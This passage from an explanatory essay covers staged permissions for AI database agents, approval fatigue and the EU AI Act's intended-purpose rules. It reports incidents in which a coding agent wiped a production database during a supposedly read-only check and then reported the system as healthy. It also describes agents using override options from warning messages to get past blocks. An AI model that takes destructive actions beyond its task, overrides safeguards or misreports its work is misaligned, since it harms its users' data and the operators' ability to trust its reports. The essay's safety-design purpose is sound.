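If an undo period reduces the loss from a bad deletion from $999g$ to $9g$, the success rate the company needs falls to 90 percent. At a borrowing weight of 0.1, Agent A qualifies with a score of 0.91, but Agent B does not, with 0.78. At a weight of 0.01, both agents score 0.725 and neither qualifies. The choice of borrowing weight therefore matters again once the company has limited the possible damage.

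### A "read-only" check that wiped a database

In the PocketOS case, the agent took a step that nobody had asked for. At Wisp, which makes blog-publishing software, an agent wiped the production database without intending to change anything. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (10 July 2026) reconstructs the accident from the agent's log.

The agent, Claude Code, used a command from Prisma, a database tool, to compare the structure of the live database with the structure that the code expected. For this comparison, Prisma needs a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that it wipes at the start of each run. The agent gave the live database's address for the shadow database too, so Prisma wiped the live database. Just before running the command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only". Afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy". Seventy-two seconds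 after the command, the first returning user registered as a new customer in the empty database.

This looks like a failure of competence, because the agent believed it was staying within its limits. A record of good conduct wouldn't have predicted it, and an agent can do many coding jobs without needing to know what a shadow database is.

Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* blames transferred trust, where an agent fixes a bug cleanly in staging and its users then give it access to production. The other explanation is that the agent got access by accident, through owner-level credentials in a file that someone had forgotten to delete. Both could be true, since people who trust an agent may also be less careful about what they leave within its reach. Wisp mainly recommends giving the agent a separate, read-only database account, which would have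 blocked the command regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The same mistake soon happened elsewhere. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that on 28 July a Claude Opus 5 agent reset a live database with the same Prisma command, deleting all 22 tables, after the developer had granted it access. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian security news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the database belonged to a personal project and the developer could recover most of the content. Unlike the agent at Wisp, this agent noticed the damage within minutes and reported it.

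Writing for the company behind Prisma, Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that warnings don't stop agents. When a warning blocks a command, the error message often includes the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task may use that option. Prisma 8 therefore has no shadow database and no reset command. Madden concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database credentials, because the agent can connect directly.

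### Staged access for Agent A

These cases suggest that the company should start Agent A with permissions under which failures are cheap, and widen them as direct evidence accumulates. With invented losses, the threshold formula and the rule of three give each stage a rough standard:

| Stage | What Agent A may do | Loss from a failure | Success rate needed | Flawless jobs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
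| Watching | Read a copy and write down what it would do | Almost none | – | – |
| Proposing | Suggest commands for a human to run | $g$ | 50% | 5 |
| Reversible actions | Run commands that the company can undo | $9g$ | 90% | 29 |
| Limited live work | Change a few live tables at quiet times | $99g$ | 99% | 299 |
| Full access | Run any command | $999g$ | 99.9% | 2,995 |

Evidence borrowed from another task helps most in the early stages. At a weight of 0.1, 200 flawless reviews would more than meet the requirement for proposing, but would meet only two thirds of the requirement for reversible actions and 7 percent of the requirement for limited live work. Agent A's actual reviews would count for less because they include ten errors.

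While Agent A watches, the company can compare the agent's plans with what the human administrator did, to see whether the agent finds the cause of a slow query and thinks of making a backup first. But the agent never has to deal with the results of its own plan, so if its first command would have stalled, the company doesn't learn what the agent would have done next. When the agent's plan differs from the administrator's solution, the agent's may be better. The copy should exclude private customer data that the agent doesn't need, because even an agent that can only read may leak what it reads.

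When an agent proposes exact commands, an engineer can check them more strictly than a plan. The resulting record can mislead, though, because it reflects the administrator's checks as well as the agent's proposals. Suppose the administrator stops 80 percent of dangerous commands, and the company counts only those that run and cause damage. After 300 proposals without damage, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on damaging commands. But 5 percent of the agent's proposals could still be dangerous, and all of those would run once the administrator stopped checking.

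At the next stage, Agent A could add an index, restore a table onto a copy or mark rows for later deletion. The company would see whether the agent notices its own mistakes and can undo them. An action labelled "reversible" may not be, because whether the company can undo it depends on the surrounding systems as much as on the command. At PocketOS, the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface allowed none. At Wisp, a command that sounded like a comparison erased everything. The company should carry out an action on a copy and undo it there before counting it as reversible. Undoing an action can still leave some effects in place, such as an email sent to the wrong customers.

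Limited live work gives the first direct evidence from the role, with real customers and competing commands. The company could allow changes to one unimportant table at night, with permissions that expire after each job. But this work is unlikely to show what happens when a command blocks thousands of orders at noon, so counting successful jobs would overstate the evidence about busy periods.

Every promotion is therefore another transfer from a safer role to a more dangerous one, and the company has to decide each time how much the earlier stage counts. For a few actions, probably no record should be enough. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a system their own company built, which sorts agents' actions into 33 classes and lets an agent earn the right to perform some of them unattended. Thirteen of the classes always need approval, however good the agent's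 record. The company promoting the agent might treat deleting backups the same way.

### When approval becomes routine

Human approval takes a lot of time. If the administrator needs two minutes to check a command, checking 3,000 commands takes 100 hours, and on simple jobs the check may take longer than the work itself. An administrator who has approved a few hundred good proposals will probably also read the next one less carefully, so the check is weakest just when the agent's long record makes people comfortable. Taneja and Weber expect people to switch off a control that interrupts them at every important action.

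Removing the checks early doesn't solve the problem. Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean approvals, a common threshold for granting independence, can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent. They propose that operators set the threshold according to the risk they will accept, and grant independence separately for each resource and class of action. Agent A could then add indexes to the orders table without asking, but would still need approval to change the customer table. The administrator would see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

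The scope of the administrator's approval also matters. In older versions of Prisma, accepting data loss meant accepting whatever the command destroyed. Madden explains that the equivalent option in Prisma 8 covers only the destructive changes listed in the current plan, such as dropping one named column. The list helps only if the administrator reads it, which the company could test by occasionally inserting a harmful command that the system would never run. If the administrator caught 16 of 20, the company could roughly estimate how much the approval step protects it and how far to discount the record Agent A built under that step.

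### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law already regulates some AI systems by role. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties its strictest requirements to a system's *intended purpose*. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Article 6 and Annex III classify certain uses as high-risk, including sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 9 requires testing these systems against measures and thresholds that the provider has set in advance to suit the intended purpose.

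Under the EU AI Act, changing a system's purpose can create new duties. Under Article 25, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's obligations. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which can include a change to the purpose it was assessed for. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so they may not apply from that date.

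Annex III does not list code review or running an ordinary company's database, so Agent A's move would probably not trigger these rules. If the company asked Agent A to rank job applicants, the rules would probably apply, and 190 correct code reviews would not replace tests designed for ranking applicants. If the provider describes the system's purpose vaguely, it is hard to say which tests are suitable.
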